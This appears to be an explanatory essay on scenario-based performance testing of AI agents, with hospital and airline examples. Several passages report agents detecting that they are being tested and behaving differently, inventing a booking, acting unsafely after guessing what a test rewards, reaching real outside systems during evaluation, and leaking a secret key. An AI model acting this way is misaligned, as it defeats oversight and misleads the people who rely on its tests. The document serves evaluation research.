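# Testing AI Agents by Their Performance in Realistic Scenarios

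## What it means to test an agent by its performance

In a performance test, an AI agent does a job, or a realistic stretch of one, and the tester judges it by what it did and how things turned out. The tester sets up a situation, gives the agent an assignment and tools, and lets it act for minutes, hours or months of simulated time. Reactor operators and air traffic controllers have long taken simulator examinations of this sort. AI developers adopted the method later because earlier language models received one prompt and returned one answer, which left little to observe. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how multi-turn tests became common as models began calling tools, changing files and databases, and adapting to what they found.

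### The booking desk

Suppose an airline wants an AI system to answer its customers' messages, and a passenger writes that she has to fly home a day early. The system must find her booking, search for seats, work out the difference in fare, make the change and confirm it. Such a system is an *agent* because it pursues a goal through a series of actions with tools. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones, so if the first flight is full, it looks for another.

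An agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It passes on the passenger's message, carries out the searches, and keeps track of the conversation. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's engineers point out. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing published research. After a researcher found faults in the grading and the tasks, the team fixed them and switched to a less restrictive harness, and the same model scored 95%. The two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the repairs.

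To test its agent, the airline writes a *scenario*. The scenario specifies a starting state (a copy of the reservation database in which the passenger holds a seat on Friday) and an assignment (to serve customers under the airline's rules). It also specifies the events that will occur (the last seat on Thursday sells while the agent is still quoting the price), the other parties (a passenger, played by an employee or a second model), and the conditions that end the test (the passenger signs off, or thirty messages have gone by). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects much the same of a simulator test of a control room. Its 2012 *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* lists initial conditions, events and their triggers, prepared answers for the people operators talk to by telephone, and criteria for stopping. Because all of this is written down, testers can run the scenario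 again and know that it is the same one.

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one scenario. Anthropic's engineers call this a "trial" and do several for each task because a model's output varies between attempts.

A *performance measure* is a quantity or judgement that records how well the agent did. The tester chooses the measures before the run. At the booking desk, they might be whether the right reservation exists at the end, whether the charge agrees with the fare rules, and how many messages the passenger had to write. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's collection of workshop papers, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), Pedro Trueba Alonso of the engineering firm Tecnatom lists measures for control rooms, including the time that actions take, their accuracy, errors, and the values of plant parameters. Most of these measures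 describe events and states, which matters with language models because what they write about their own work may not match what happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the agent may end the conversation by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

To judge whether an agent performs well enough, testers need a *performance standard* as well as a measure. The standard is the value of the measure that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance, such as making the right reservation in at least 98 out of 100 runs. *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel's paper on nuclear control rooms, distinguishes the measure from the standard and describes four sources for a standard: an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system that people already accept,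 norms from tests of many systems, or expert judgement. The airline could use the second source and set the standard at its current staff's error rate.

### Questions, single skills and real use

The airline can learn about its agent in other ways, some much cheaper, but the results are easy to mistake for measurements of performance.

A *knowledge test* asks the agent questions about its job, such as whether a passenger on the lowest fare may change her flight on the day of departure. The agent writes an answer, and no reservation changes. A few hundred questions can cover every clause of the fare rules, including clauses for situations that no scenario will ever reach. Scenarios are poor at such coverage. Cem Kaner, a software tester who did much to define scenario testing in his field, names coverage as the method's main remaining problem in *Pattern*. He writes that one commonly hears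 of scenario-driven efforts that exercised only 30% of a program's lines of code. A wrong answer to a question is also easier to interpret than a failed run, which can have a dozen causes. But a right answer doesn't show that the agent will apply the rule when it matters, with an upset passenger on the line and four other things to keep track of.

A *test of one isolated skill* does require the agent to do something. For example, a tester might give it the phrase "next Thursday, after work" and check whether it produces a correct search. Such a test helps with diagnosis because a failure shows which part is faulty. In *Scenario Testing*, a set of tutorial notes, Kaner advises testers to try each feature by itself before they attempt any scenario, because a broken feature blocks everything after it, and once it is fixed, the next broken feature does the same. Alonso recommends a similar order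 for control rooms. Partial tests should examine every element in detail first, because the final test of the whole has too little time and too few observers to do so.

A system can fail even when each of its components works. O'Hara and Wachtel object to the old habit of calling a complex system valid once its components have proved reliable, since this ignores how hardware, software and people affect one another. The booking agent may search, quote and take payment correctly, and still charge the passenger for a seat that sold between the quote and the payment. Separate tests of searching, quoting and paying would miss this fault because it lies in the order and timing of the steps, so a test must include several steps to reveal it. Such a test can also show how an early mistake affects later steps. If an agent misreads the date in its first action, it will carry out the remaining steps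 competently but for the wrong day.

Another method is *observation of real use*, in which the airline reads the records of the agent's conversations with actual passengers once it is in service. Only these records show what passengers ask for, in what words and how often. Anthropic's engineers say this kind of monitoring catches problems that artificial tests miss, and they warn that tests can create false confidence if they do not match how people use the product. They also list drawbacks. Passengers encounter faults before the airline knows about them, and the records do not show what the right answer was.

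Testers who observe an agent in real use also cannot choose when particular conditions arise. A storm that cancels forty flights in one night may not happen this year. O'Hara and Wachtel note that where failure could endanger people, testing the actual system under accident conditions is not feasible. Testers would not cause a real loss of coolant, for example, to see how the crew responds. In a performance test, the tester can choose the storm, repeat it twenty times, and know beforehand what a good result would look like.

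The tester controls the conditions in a simulated storm, but must infer from the agent's performance there how it will do in a real one. NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, a methodological study of control-room tests, makes this inference the central requirement. It requires a "logical and defensible" path from the test results to a prediction of performance under actual operating conditions. Records of real use need no such argument for the conditions they cover, but they provide no evidence about other conditions, for which an airline still needs the simulator.

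### Performance without a scenario, and the reverse

A test is performance-based if its result depends on what the agent does, and scenario-based if it puts the agent in a situation with a beginning, a purpose and a course of events. A test can have either property without the other, though writers on AI evaluation often use the two terms interchangeably.

A timed typing test requires a performance but has no realistic scenario. The candidate really types, and the examiner counts words and errors, but the text isn't a letter anyone needs, and no phone calls interrupt the work. A written question can have a scenario without a performance. If it asks, "The pressure is falling and two gauges disagree. What do you do first?", the scenario may be very good, but the candidate only describes an action instead of taking one. A bare question about fare rules has neither a scenario nor a performance,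 while the booking desk has both.

What counts as a "scenario" is a little unclear. A typing test also has a starting state, an instruction and a stopping point, but nothing happens during it that changes which action is right. Perhaps the most useful thing to check in a test called a scenario is whether a candidate could pass by choosing every action at the start and carrying them out without observing what happens.

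The second mix-up is more serious for AI agents. A language model can write a sensible paragraph about what it would do in an emergency, but the paragraph may not match how it would act. The only way to find out is to run a test in which the model has the controls.

### Where the terms come from

"Performance-based test" is an established term in nuclear control-room validation, the procedure by which a plant's designers show that a crew can run the plant safely from a given control room. The NRC's review model defines such tests as ones that assess the performance of personnel, including their subjective opinions, in order to evaluate a design. The crew does the work, but the test evaluates the hardware, software and people together. When they miss a criterion, the NRC's reviewers expect the designers to record a discrepancy and resolve it. A test of an AI agent is more like this than like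 an examination of one person, because the tester judges a model and a harness in combination, and a change to either may fix a failure.

The word "scenario" has a longer history, though sources disagree about when it began. Kaner (2003), in *An Introduction to Scenario Testing*, traces its popularity to American military planning in the 1950s. In a later tutorial, he quotes Walker, who dates the word's analytical use to the early 1960s at the RAND Corporation, where researchers defined states of the world in which weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. The RAND usage is close to what an agent tester means by the word.

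In software, the usual reference for scenario testing is Kaner's 2003 article, though it did not introduce the term. Lecture slides by Kaner (2001) already list scenario testing among the approaches to black-box testing, in which the tester works from the outside and ignores the code. The article describes a scenario as a hypothetical story that helps a person think through a complex problem or system. A good scenario test, in Kaner's account, is based on a story that is motivating, credible and complex, and its result is easy to evaluate. His example, which he calls loosely based on real events, is a desktop publishing program that did not let users paste a picture into a small zone near the top of the page. Testers reported the fault, but the programmers declined to fix it. The testers then found a mother whose Girl Scout newsletter had its logo in that zone, and still nothing happened.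 Finally they found an advertisement for a rival product with a graphic in the same place. The program could not reproduce the advertisement, although the marketing manager liked to boast that it could do anything the rival could. The fault was then fixed in a week.

All three reports described the same fault. The story added a reason to care about it, and a good part of Kaner's advice concerns how to persuade people with influence over the product. Agent testers have less use for that advice than for the aim of a scenario test as he states it in *Pattern*, which is to show that the program will fail when an experienced user asks it to do real work.

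Automated driving has a stricter definition of a scenario than a story. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) defines a scene as a snapshot of everything present and a scenario as a sequence of scenes, usually including the automated vehicle and its interactions. In the standard's example, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is a trigger, the car is expected to slow and stop, and the pedestrian's arrival on the far side can trigger whatever comes next. A *test scenario* is a scenario intended for testing, and it may include additional items such as success criteria. ISO thus separates the situation from how it is judged, and the same separation distinguishes the typing test from the question about the gauges. ISO's companion document, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), followed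 a month later and gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety during a vehicle's development.

The airline has three questions to answer. The first is how to design a test with realistic situations, measures that record what matters, and results that would be much the same next week. The second is how its test compares with the examinations that reactor operators and air traffic controllers must pass, and what happens when an agent takes one of those. The third, and hardest, is what the airline has learned if the agent passes easily. The NRC warns designers not to fill their tests with scenarios for which only positive outcomes are expected. An agent that has handled a hundred plain rebookings without an error can evidently handle plain rebookings, but that record may not predict how it would perform on the night of the storm.

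## How a scenario is built and what makes it realistic

A booking desk deals with one passenger at a time, so a scenario for it can be over in thirty messages. Many other jobs last a whole shift, and an early mistake can still cause trouble hours later. In one invented example, an agent runs a hospital's medicine-supply desk for eight simulated hours, from 22:00 to 06:00. Wards send it 40 orders during the night. The agent decides what leaves the storeroom, what has to wait and whom to tell, then writes a handover note for the day clerk.

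### The parts of a scenario

The *initial state* is everything that is true when the agent starts. Here it consists of a stock database, twelve orders already waiting, a delivery due at 00:30 and a message from the evening clerk. The database lists 26 vials of one antibiotic, but the shelf holds 20, and the clerk's message mentions the error. In its study of control-room tests, the NRC asks for any "prior history" that operators need to understand the state of the plant. Real clerks take over partway through the night and inherit other people's mistakes, so an agent that starts with a clean database has an easier job than they do.

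The *assignment* states the job and its rules. In the supply desk scenario, the agent must run the desk until 06:00, follow the attached rules and leave a note. One of the rules, from the chief pharmacist, is to keep ten vials of the antibiotic for intensive care. The assignment should not include hints. If it warned that instructions might conflict, the test would no longer show whether the agent notices a conflict by itself.

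The *scheduled events* are what will happen during the night whatever the agent does.

| Simulated time | Event | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 to 05:30 | The other 28 orders arrive | Some are urgent and some only claim to be |
| 00:30 (hour three) | The delivery van breaks down, and 60 vials of the antibiotic will not come before 07:00 | Wards have asked for 34 vials and the shelf holds 20 |
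| 02:20 (hour five) | The night manager tells the agent to send all remaining vials to the surgical ward | The pharmacist's rule reserves ten for intensive care |
| 06:00 | The shift ends and the handover note is due | The day clerk will know only what the note contains |

An author can tie an event to the clock, to the value of some quantity or to another event. The manager's message comes at 02:20 in every run, so an agent that has sent out all twenty vials by then faces no conflict, and the tester has to record that part of the scenario as untested. If the author tied the message to the stock level instead, every agent would face the conflict, but at different hours and after different amounts of work.

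The *other parties* are the ward nurses, the van driver, the night manager and a pharmacist on call. For each of them, the author decides what they know, what they want and what they will mention without being asked. The pharmacist could settle the conflict in one sentence, but only if the agent calls her. In control-room tests, test staff play the people on the other end of the telephone. According to the NRC's study, their prepared answers don't cover everything, because operators ask things that nobody anticipated.

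*Tools and permissions* determine which mistakes are possible. The agent can read and change the stock database, send messages and book a courier. If the software refused to release reserved vials, the agent could not break the pharmacist's rule, and the message at 02:20 would test very little. The information the agent can reach also determines which mistakes it can make. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published in June 2026, with twelve office and customer-service scenarios. The testers deliberately left irrelevant and sensitive files within the agent's reach, because removing them in advance would have made some of the agent's decisions for it.

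Finally, the *ending conditions* stop the run. The supply desk closes at 06:00 on the simulated clock, and a cap on the number of actions stops an agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress. The Singapore institute capped runs at 60 steps, and the Korean institute capped them at 150 messages. In the Singapore institute's runs of the Korean scenarios, 17 of 180 attempts hit the cap, and the testers left them out of the scores. The percentages therefore cover only finished runs and overstate the performance of an agent that often fails to finish.

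Two teams can build the same scenario differently, even when it is written out in this detail. The institutes in Singapore and Korea ran the same scenarios on the same three models and used the same scoring criteria, but each built its own harness and tools. One model completed every part of the task correctly in 35 of 60 runs of the Singapore scenarios on Singapore's set-up, and in 21 of 60 on Korea's.

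### Choosing which nights to test

A scenario represents one night out of thousands, so the hospital has to choose nights that support conclusions about the ones it did not test. The NRC's study treats this as sampling. Control room designers first describe the range of conditions the plant can meet, then pick a set that varies along every dimension likely to affect performance. The study names three dimensions. Plant conditions run from ordinary start-ups to accidents worse than the plant's design allows for. Personnel tasks include both following procedures and working things out. Situational factors include fatigue, noise and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet spell. Each scenario combines all three, so a small set can cover a wide range of conditions. O'Hara and Wachtel add that designers plan for single failures, while experience shows that several often happen together. Scenarios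 with only one failure each would miss these combinations.

For the supply desk, the dimensions might be the number of orders, the kind of disruption, how many people want the same item and how reliable the records are. The hospital's incident log would show how often each occurs.

The NRC's study warns testers against choosing scenarios that can only turn out well, avoiding those that demand a lot of simulation, data collection or analysis, and favouring familiar, well-structured events that match the written procedures. In AI testing, the strongest temptation is probably to choose tasks that a program can score, though that isn't always a mistake. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and rostering nurses, because a mathematical solver can compute the best plan and grade every other plan against it. They then added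 missing facts of the sort that staff know but records omit, such as a truck that broke down that morning. The tasks cover only decisions with a computable best answer, which leaves out decisions such as whether to overrule a night manager.

A set of scenarios can also cover the range of conditions without matching how often each one occurs. Suppose that deliveries fail on one night in twenty, and the hospital writes ten scenarios, five of them with a failed delivery. The agent succeeds in all five scenarios with normal deliveries and two of the five with failed ones, so it scores 70%. Weighted by how often each kind of night occurs, its expected success rate is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 40%, or 97%. The hospital needs both this forecast and the separate result for failed deliveries, because an agent that succeeds on 97% of nights but fails on most nights when a delivery doesn't arrive should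 not manage antibiotics unsupervised.

Testers can take a scenario's conditions from a good model of the risks, if one exists. One NRC study tested a digital control system with cases from a test reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, which models the sequences of failures that can end in an accident. The researchers selected the situations in which the safety system would have to act, simulated the pressures, temperatures and flows in each, and fed the signals to the system. They also used thirteen failure models to vary the timing, the component faults and the behaviour of the process. Few organisations that use AI agents have such a thorough model of their risks, and even the nuclear industry has not made scenario selection routine. A review of the industry's experience (OECD-NEA, 2021) lists scenario identification among the subjects on which testers still lack specific guidance.

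### Surface, dynamics and consequences

People who call a scenario realistic can mean at least three things. *Surface* realism is about how things look, such as the layout of the screens, the names of the wards and the format of a delivery notice. Realism of *dynamics* is about how the situation changes, both by itself and in response to the agent. If the agent allocates six vials, the stock should fall by six, and a nurse whose order goes unanswered should ask again. Realism of *consequences* means that actions take the same time and resources, and have the same effects, as they would in the job. A courier sent across town is gone for fifty minutes, and a ward that receives no antibiotic has to change a patient's treatment.

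The NRC's study requires a great deal of all three in a main control room, down to the noise of the air-handling units. Readings must arrive with the same delays as in the plant, and the test must allow time for workers to put on protective clothing if they would need it to enter a radioactive area. More generally, O'Hara and Wachtel judge a test by how far it departs from the real system in ways that affect performance. They would allow a simpler imitation of a remote control station, depending on how complex, important and time-sensitive the actions there are. By this standard, a single text message can stand in for the van driver at the supply desk, but the ward nurses need more work.

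Dynamics matter most for inferring an agent's competence. They include consequences inside the scenario, because an early choice should make later choices easier or harder. A simulated hospital supply desk could have perfect letterheads but a database that never changes. An agent could then promise the same vials to three wards, and nothing would go wrong until the tester checked the arithmetic. The agent would never have to recover from its own mistake, which is a large part of working a night shift. Testers would learn far more about how the agent allocates scarce medicine from a plain text version in which stock levels stayed correct.

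Surface details also matter when the tester wants to infer what the agent will choose to do, such as whether it respects the pharmacist's reserve when nobody is checking. Crude details can reveal that the scenario is a test, and the agent may then behave differently. Visual polish may matter less than expected, however. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

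Baek and colleagues gave their agents copies of widely used tool servers, adjusted timestamps to fit the story and disguised local addresses and file paths. Most of these tools ran locally with no internet access, although the Korean set-up connected to a real Slack workspace. The more closely an environment resembles a real one, the more carefully testers have to isolate it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes how agents under test reached a real outside system in 2026, even while recognising a public evaluation.

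### Simulated people

The staff are the hardest part of the supply desk to imitate. Human actors could play the nurses and the manager, but a test with a hundred runs would need a hundred nights of acting. Most testers therefore have a second language model play each person from a description of who she is and what she wants. This *simulated user* costs little and can repeat the role for every run, but the evidence so far suggests that it is much more pleasant to deal with than real members of the public.

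In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between human and simulated customers on tau-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same and changed only who played the customer. In one condition, 451 people played the role, in three groups that each covered all the tasks. In the other, 31 language models played it in turn.

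The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people, and most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, up to 77.8%. The records suggest that this is because simulated customers were easier to deal with. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers tend to open with their full name, email address and order number, while a real customer writes only that she needs help with a return. When things went wrong, people complained and made accusations, while simulators more often changed the subject politely. The paper calls the result an "easy mode", in which the agent doesn't have to get information from irritated customers.

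Zhou and colleagues scored each of a simulator's measured habits against the human figure. The score is 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100, where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, so a perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o's politeness, at 49 against 15.3 for people, scores about 48. They averaged these results within four kinds of behaviour, giving four scores: style, amount of information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. A fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator follows its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and a sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the service match human ratings. The User-Sim Index is the mean of all six. One group of people compared with another scores 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models did not reliably do better.

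The components are more informative than the overall index, because a simulator can sound unlike a person and still give about the right score. GPT-4o resembled people poorly in style, with 31.5 out of 100, yet it had the smallest error on success rates in the paper's main comparison, 0.096 against 0.081 between groups of people. Conversely, when the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to include what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error on success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. That trial used only 50 tasks, so it shows only that adding such information can make a simulator worse.

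The people in this study were crowd workers pretending to be customers. Some may have mixed up their instructions, which would also lower the agent's success rate, so the simulated users' kindness may not explain the whole gap of up to 14 points. The agent succeeded less often with four simulators trained specially to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following a complicated role.

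Tang and colleagues tried to build a better stand-in for a human operator from recordings. In their tasks, the operator knows things that the agent's records lack but answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent cannot ask whether there is anything else it should know. The four models they tested produced a first plan that was impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks when they had to ask for the missing facts, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start.

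Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies. They differed most strikingly from an ordinary simulated operator when the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to such plans, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulator left out the fact in only 7%, so the agent could fix its plan without having asked a good question.

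The researchers then split the simulated operator's work into steps. A program first randomly draws the type of reply (accept, reject, hint or correct) and its length, at rates taken from the human sessions. A language model next selects the facts that the agent's question covers, and a second call to the model writes the reply, using real human replies as examples of style. This version withheld the correcting fact in 48% of cases. Its average distance from human behaviour across eleven measures was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the ordinary simulator. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

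It is less clear whether this changes how an agent is judged. With one agent on 22 tasks, the final plans were about equally good with people and with either simulator. The final plan was impossible in six of 79 sessions with people (7.6%) and four of 66 with the ordinary simulator (6.1%). First plans differed more and, unexpectedly, failed more often with the ordinary simulator (48.5%) than with people (32.9%). So an unrealistic partner can make one stage of a task harder and another easier. Both simulators also followed the same programmed rule about which questions to answer, and Tang and colleagues note that this may have limited the difference between them.

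Simulated people can also damage a scenario. In one of the Korean booking runs, the agent reported that it could not find a confirmation, and the simulated customer invented a reservation number, flight times and a price. The agent then carried on as if the trip existed. In about 5% of the Singapore institute's runs, the simulated user began to act as the assistant and offered to help the agent, though these exchanges usually returned to normal after a few turns. Baek and colleagues reduced the inventions by giving the simulated user more facts about its own situation, but a user given too many facts may recite them.

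The supply desk scenario needs someone to play a hurried night manager and a pharmacist who answers what she is asked. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the whole test with simulators, then having people play the roles in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### Agents that recognise a test

Testers of control rooms have long allowed for participants who behave as they think the testers expect, which O'Hara and Wachtel list among the threats to a valid test. A related problem is that AI agents may work out from what they see that they are in a test, even though nobody tells them, and then act differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

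Baek and colleagues rarely saw an agent conclude that its environment was artificial, and they saw it only in the flight-booking scenario, which had the most complicated interface. One agent got a card error, decided that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, reasoned that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and planned to enter the flights in the user's calendar. A tester can learn little from either behaviour about what the agent would do with a real airline.

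*SayDo* provides the newest measurements of how often a model's reasoning shows suspicion of a test. Among runs with a hazardous task and readable reasoning, the rate was 19% when the model gave a single answer and 6% when it controlled the robot step by step. These percentages are not typical of agents in general. Most of the cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion, and the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for a firm estimate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one assessment of its behaviour.

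All of these figures count only suspicions that a model writes down, and an agent could recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, "not always verbalized". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and asked them whether each came from a test or from real use. The frontier models did well above chance. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where the score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not be thinking about it during a task, so these scores are closer to an upper estimate than to a rate of suspicion at work.

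Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the caution, the test understates how often the model would be dangerous in use. But the danger may also be most obvious in the scenarios that look most like tests, and that alone could explain the gap. Suspicion also did not reliably lead to caution. In one run, the model considered that a test might reward refusal, decided that pouring the liquid was probably the expected response in this one, and poured it. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because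 the model voiced its suspicion so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Some details that reveal a simulation are easy to fix. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated habitat that agents recognized as fake in early versions, because sensor timestamps counted up from zero and people had placeholder names. The researchers added calendar dates and made each tool call advance the clock a little. After the fixes, words such as "simulation" appeared in the agents' reports in only three of 672 runs, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of those three. The researchers acknowledge that this result shows what the agents wrote and doesn't guarantee that they believed the habitat was real.

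The repaired clock is itself a clue that the environment is simulated. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents weigh honesty, confidentiality and getting the job done, one group of agents treated the environment as simulated mostly because they noticed time moving forward with each tool call, but they never treated the people or the data as constructed for them. At the supply desk, an agent that notices the odd clock may still take the nurses' requests seriously, while one that decides the manager's message is a trap is responding to a test instead of doing the job.

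*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes two sources of an agent's awareness that it is being tested, an unrealistic environment and the task itself. Making the environment's clocks more realistic will not help with the second. A failed delivery and a conflicting order in one night may look arranged however good the database is, especially as authors make scenarios harder.

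One way to make a scenario realistic is to start from a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes records of real sessions and has the agent under test continue them. To check realism, a judge model compares a continued session with a real one and picks the more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks the test, and the researchers look at whether this rate drops from the original session to its continuation. Some of the real sessions contain misbehaviour, so that the judge cannot identify a test by misbehaviour alone. Other researchers have replayed anonymised conversations from real use up to some point and had a new model write the next reply. *Improving Evaluation Realism* reports that this brings the rate of evaluation awareness close to that in ordinary traffic.

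Replay is limited because the record contains only what the nurses wrote to the clerk who was on duty. Once the agent does something the clerk did not, a simulator has to supply the reply. This limit is obvious over a long shift, where the first hour can be real but the hospital has no record of what would have followed the agent's own decisions at 00:30.

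## How performance is defined and scored

The hospital wants its night agent to keep the wards supplied, but that aim is too vague to score. An agent could meet it in a sense by sending out every order at 05:59, or by giving all the antibiotic to the first ward that asked. Before the first run, the testers have to turn the aim into measures and set a limit for each.

### From an aim to a standard

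A measure of promptness has to allow for orders that no agent could fill. The wards want 34 vials of the antibiotic, but the shelf holds 20 and the van has broken down. If the testers counted an order as handled only when the agent sent the item within thirty minutes, they would mark the agent down for the van. They could also accept a prompt message telling the ward that the item isn't coming, but they should do so only when the stock really is unavailable. Otherwise an agent could turn down all forty orders and score 100%.

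The standard also needs a *tolerance*, the shortfall the hospital will accept. If its day clerks handle about nine in ten orders within the half hour, the hospital might require the agent to handle 36 out of 40 in the same time.

A performance standard can include an exact number and still fail to define failure. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, the manual for licensing US reactor operators, gives the example of a standard that tells the operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). The NRC does not accept this standard as objective because it sets no lower pressure at which the operator has failed. She could wait until the pressure reached 0 psi, start the pump and still comply, although everyone expected her to start it much sooner. The NRC advises examiners to ask how an operator could fail the task as well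 as how she could complete it. A usable standard would add a lower limit, such as a rule that the pump must be running by the time pressure falls to 1,000 psi.

There should be a reason for the second number. The NRC prefers boundaries that already matter to the plant, such as the point at which a safety function is lost or the crew has to switch to a different strategy. Where no such point exists, the chief examiner and the plant's operating company may agree on a value or a reasonable time. The supply desk has both kinds of boundary. If a patient in intensive care needs her next dose at 03:30, the vial must reach the ward by then, whether or not anyone is running a test. The thirty-minute limit is an agreed one, since a ward is hardly worse off after 31 minutes than after 30.

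Examiners must also be able to observe whether the operator met the standard, so the NRC rules out standards such as "understanding" what a plant response means. Likewise, when the night manager asks for the reserved vials at 02:20, a usable standard would be "the agent calls the pharmacist before releasing any of the ten reserved vials", not "the agent notices the conflict with the pharmacist's rule". Standards like the second are more tempting with AI agents than with people because testers can search the reasoning that many models write out for signs of noticing, even though that reasoning may not match what the model does.

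### Outcome and process

An *outcome measure* records the final state, such as which items reached which wards. A *process measure* records how the agent got there. One of the night's forty orders is for morphine, a controlled medicine, and the hospital's rules require a second person's signature before it leaves the storeroom. If the agent releases the morphine without that signature, the right dose may still reach the right patient on time and the stock count will be correct, so these outcome measures would not detect the violation.

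Most agent tests rely on outcomes because a job usually has several acceptable solutions, and a test that prescribes the steps will fail an agent that finds a better sequence. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks include filing an expense claim from evidence spread over emails, bank records and an old report, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent may reach in any order.

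The same designers give examples of problems that checking only the final state can miss. A test that checked only the points along a route would accept driving directions when the user had asked for the shortest walk. An agent can upload a project to a code repository as instructed, but also publish a secret access key in one of the files. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. The designers check for side effects like these on some tasks and report them separately from the score.

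Testers can often score compliance with a process rule as an outcome by having the environment keep a record. For example, if a storeroom's software logs the signatures for every item released, a program can check for missing signatures after the run. The agent must not be able to write to that log, or it could forge a signature.

Process measures also help to explain failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 122 runs in which an agent had genuinely failed and identified the earliest mistake that caused each failure. They classed each mistake as one of planning, execution, or checking whether a step had worked. Planning and checking mistakes far outnumbered execution mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, a pattern that the success rate alone could not have revealed.

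*OSWorld 2.0* labels runs by whether the agent handled a difficulty built into the task, failed because of it, or never faced it. For example, a supply-desk run in which the vials are gone before the manager asks for them would count as one where the agent never faced the difficulty.

### What each kind of grading misses

A program that checks the final state costs little to run and applies the same test every time, but it misses anything its author didn't anticipate, including correct solutions. In tau-bench, a customer-service test, a program compares the final database with the expected one. Zhou and colleagues asked people who had taken the place of the simulated customers whether the agent had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the runs marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program's result also doesn't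 distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal under the airline's policy.

The program isn't necessarily at fault in all these disagreements. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the airline's rules forbid. Later audits also found errors in the tasks and scoring of this version of tau-bench. But checkers do make mistakes. Dong and colleagues judged that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures on five computer-use tests were scored wrongly. They did not look for mistakes among the recorded successes.

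A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each of which the work either meets or does not. A grader can use one to assess a report or plan that no program could compare with a single expected answer. But a rubric mostly lists what the work should contain, so it may miss things that should not be there. In its version of a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore also checks each document against the source files. A document with a material invention gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. The handover note at the supply desk needs a similar check, because it could mention the van, the shortage and the reserved vials, as the rubric requires, but also include a delivery that nobody has arranged.

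In large tests, another language model, called a *model judge*, often applies the rubric. It can read thousands of documents, but its ratings may differ from people's. When GPT-5.1 rated the tau-bench conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Zhou and colleagues also scored the agreement between sets of ratings, with 100 for a perfect match. Separate groups of people scored 97.4 against one another, and no model in the main comparison scored above 78.3.

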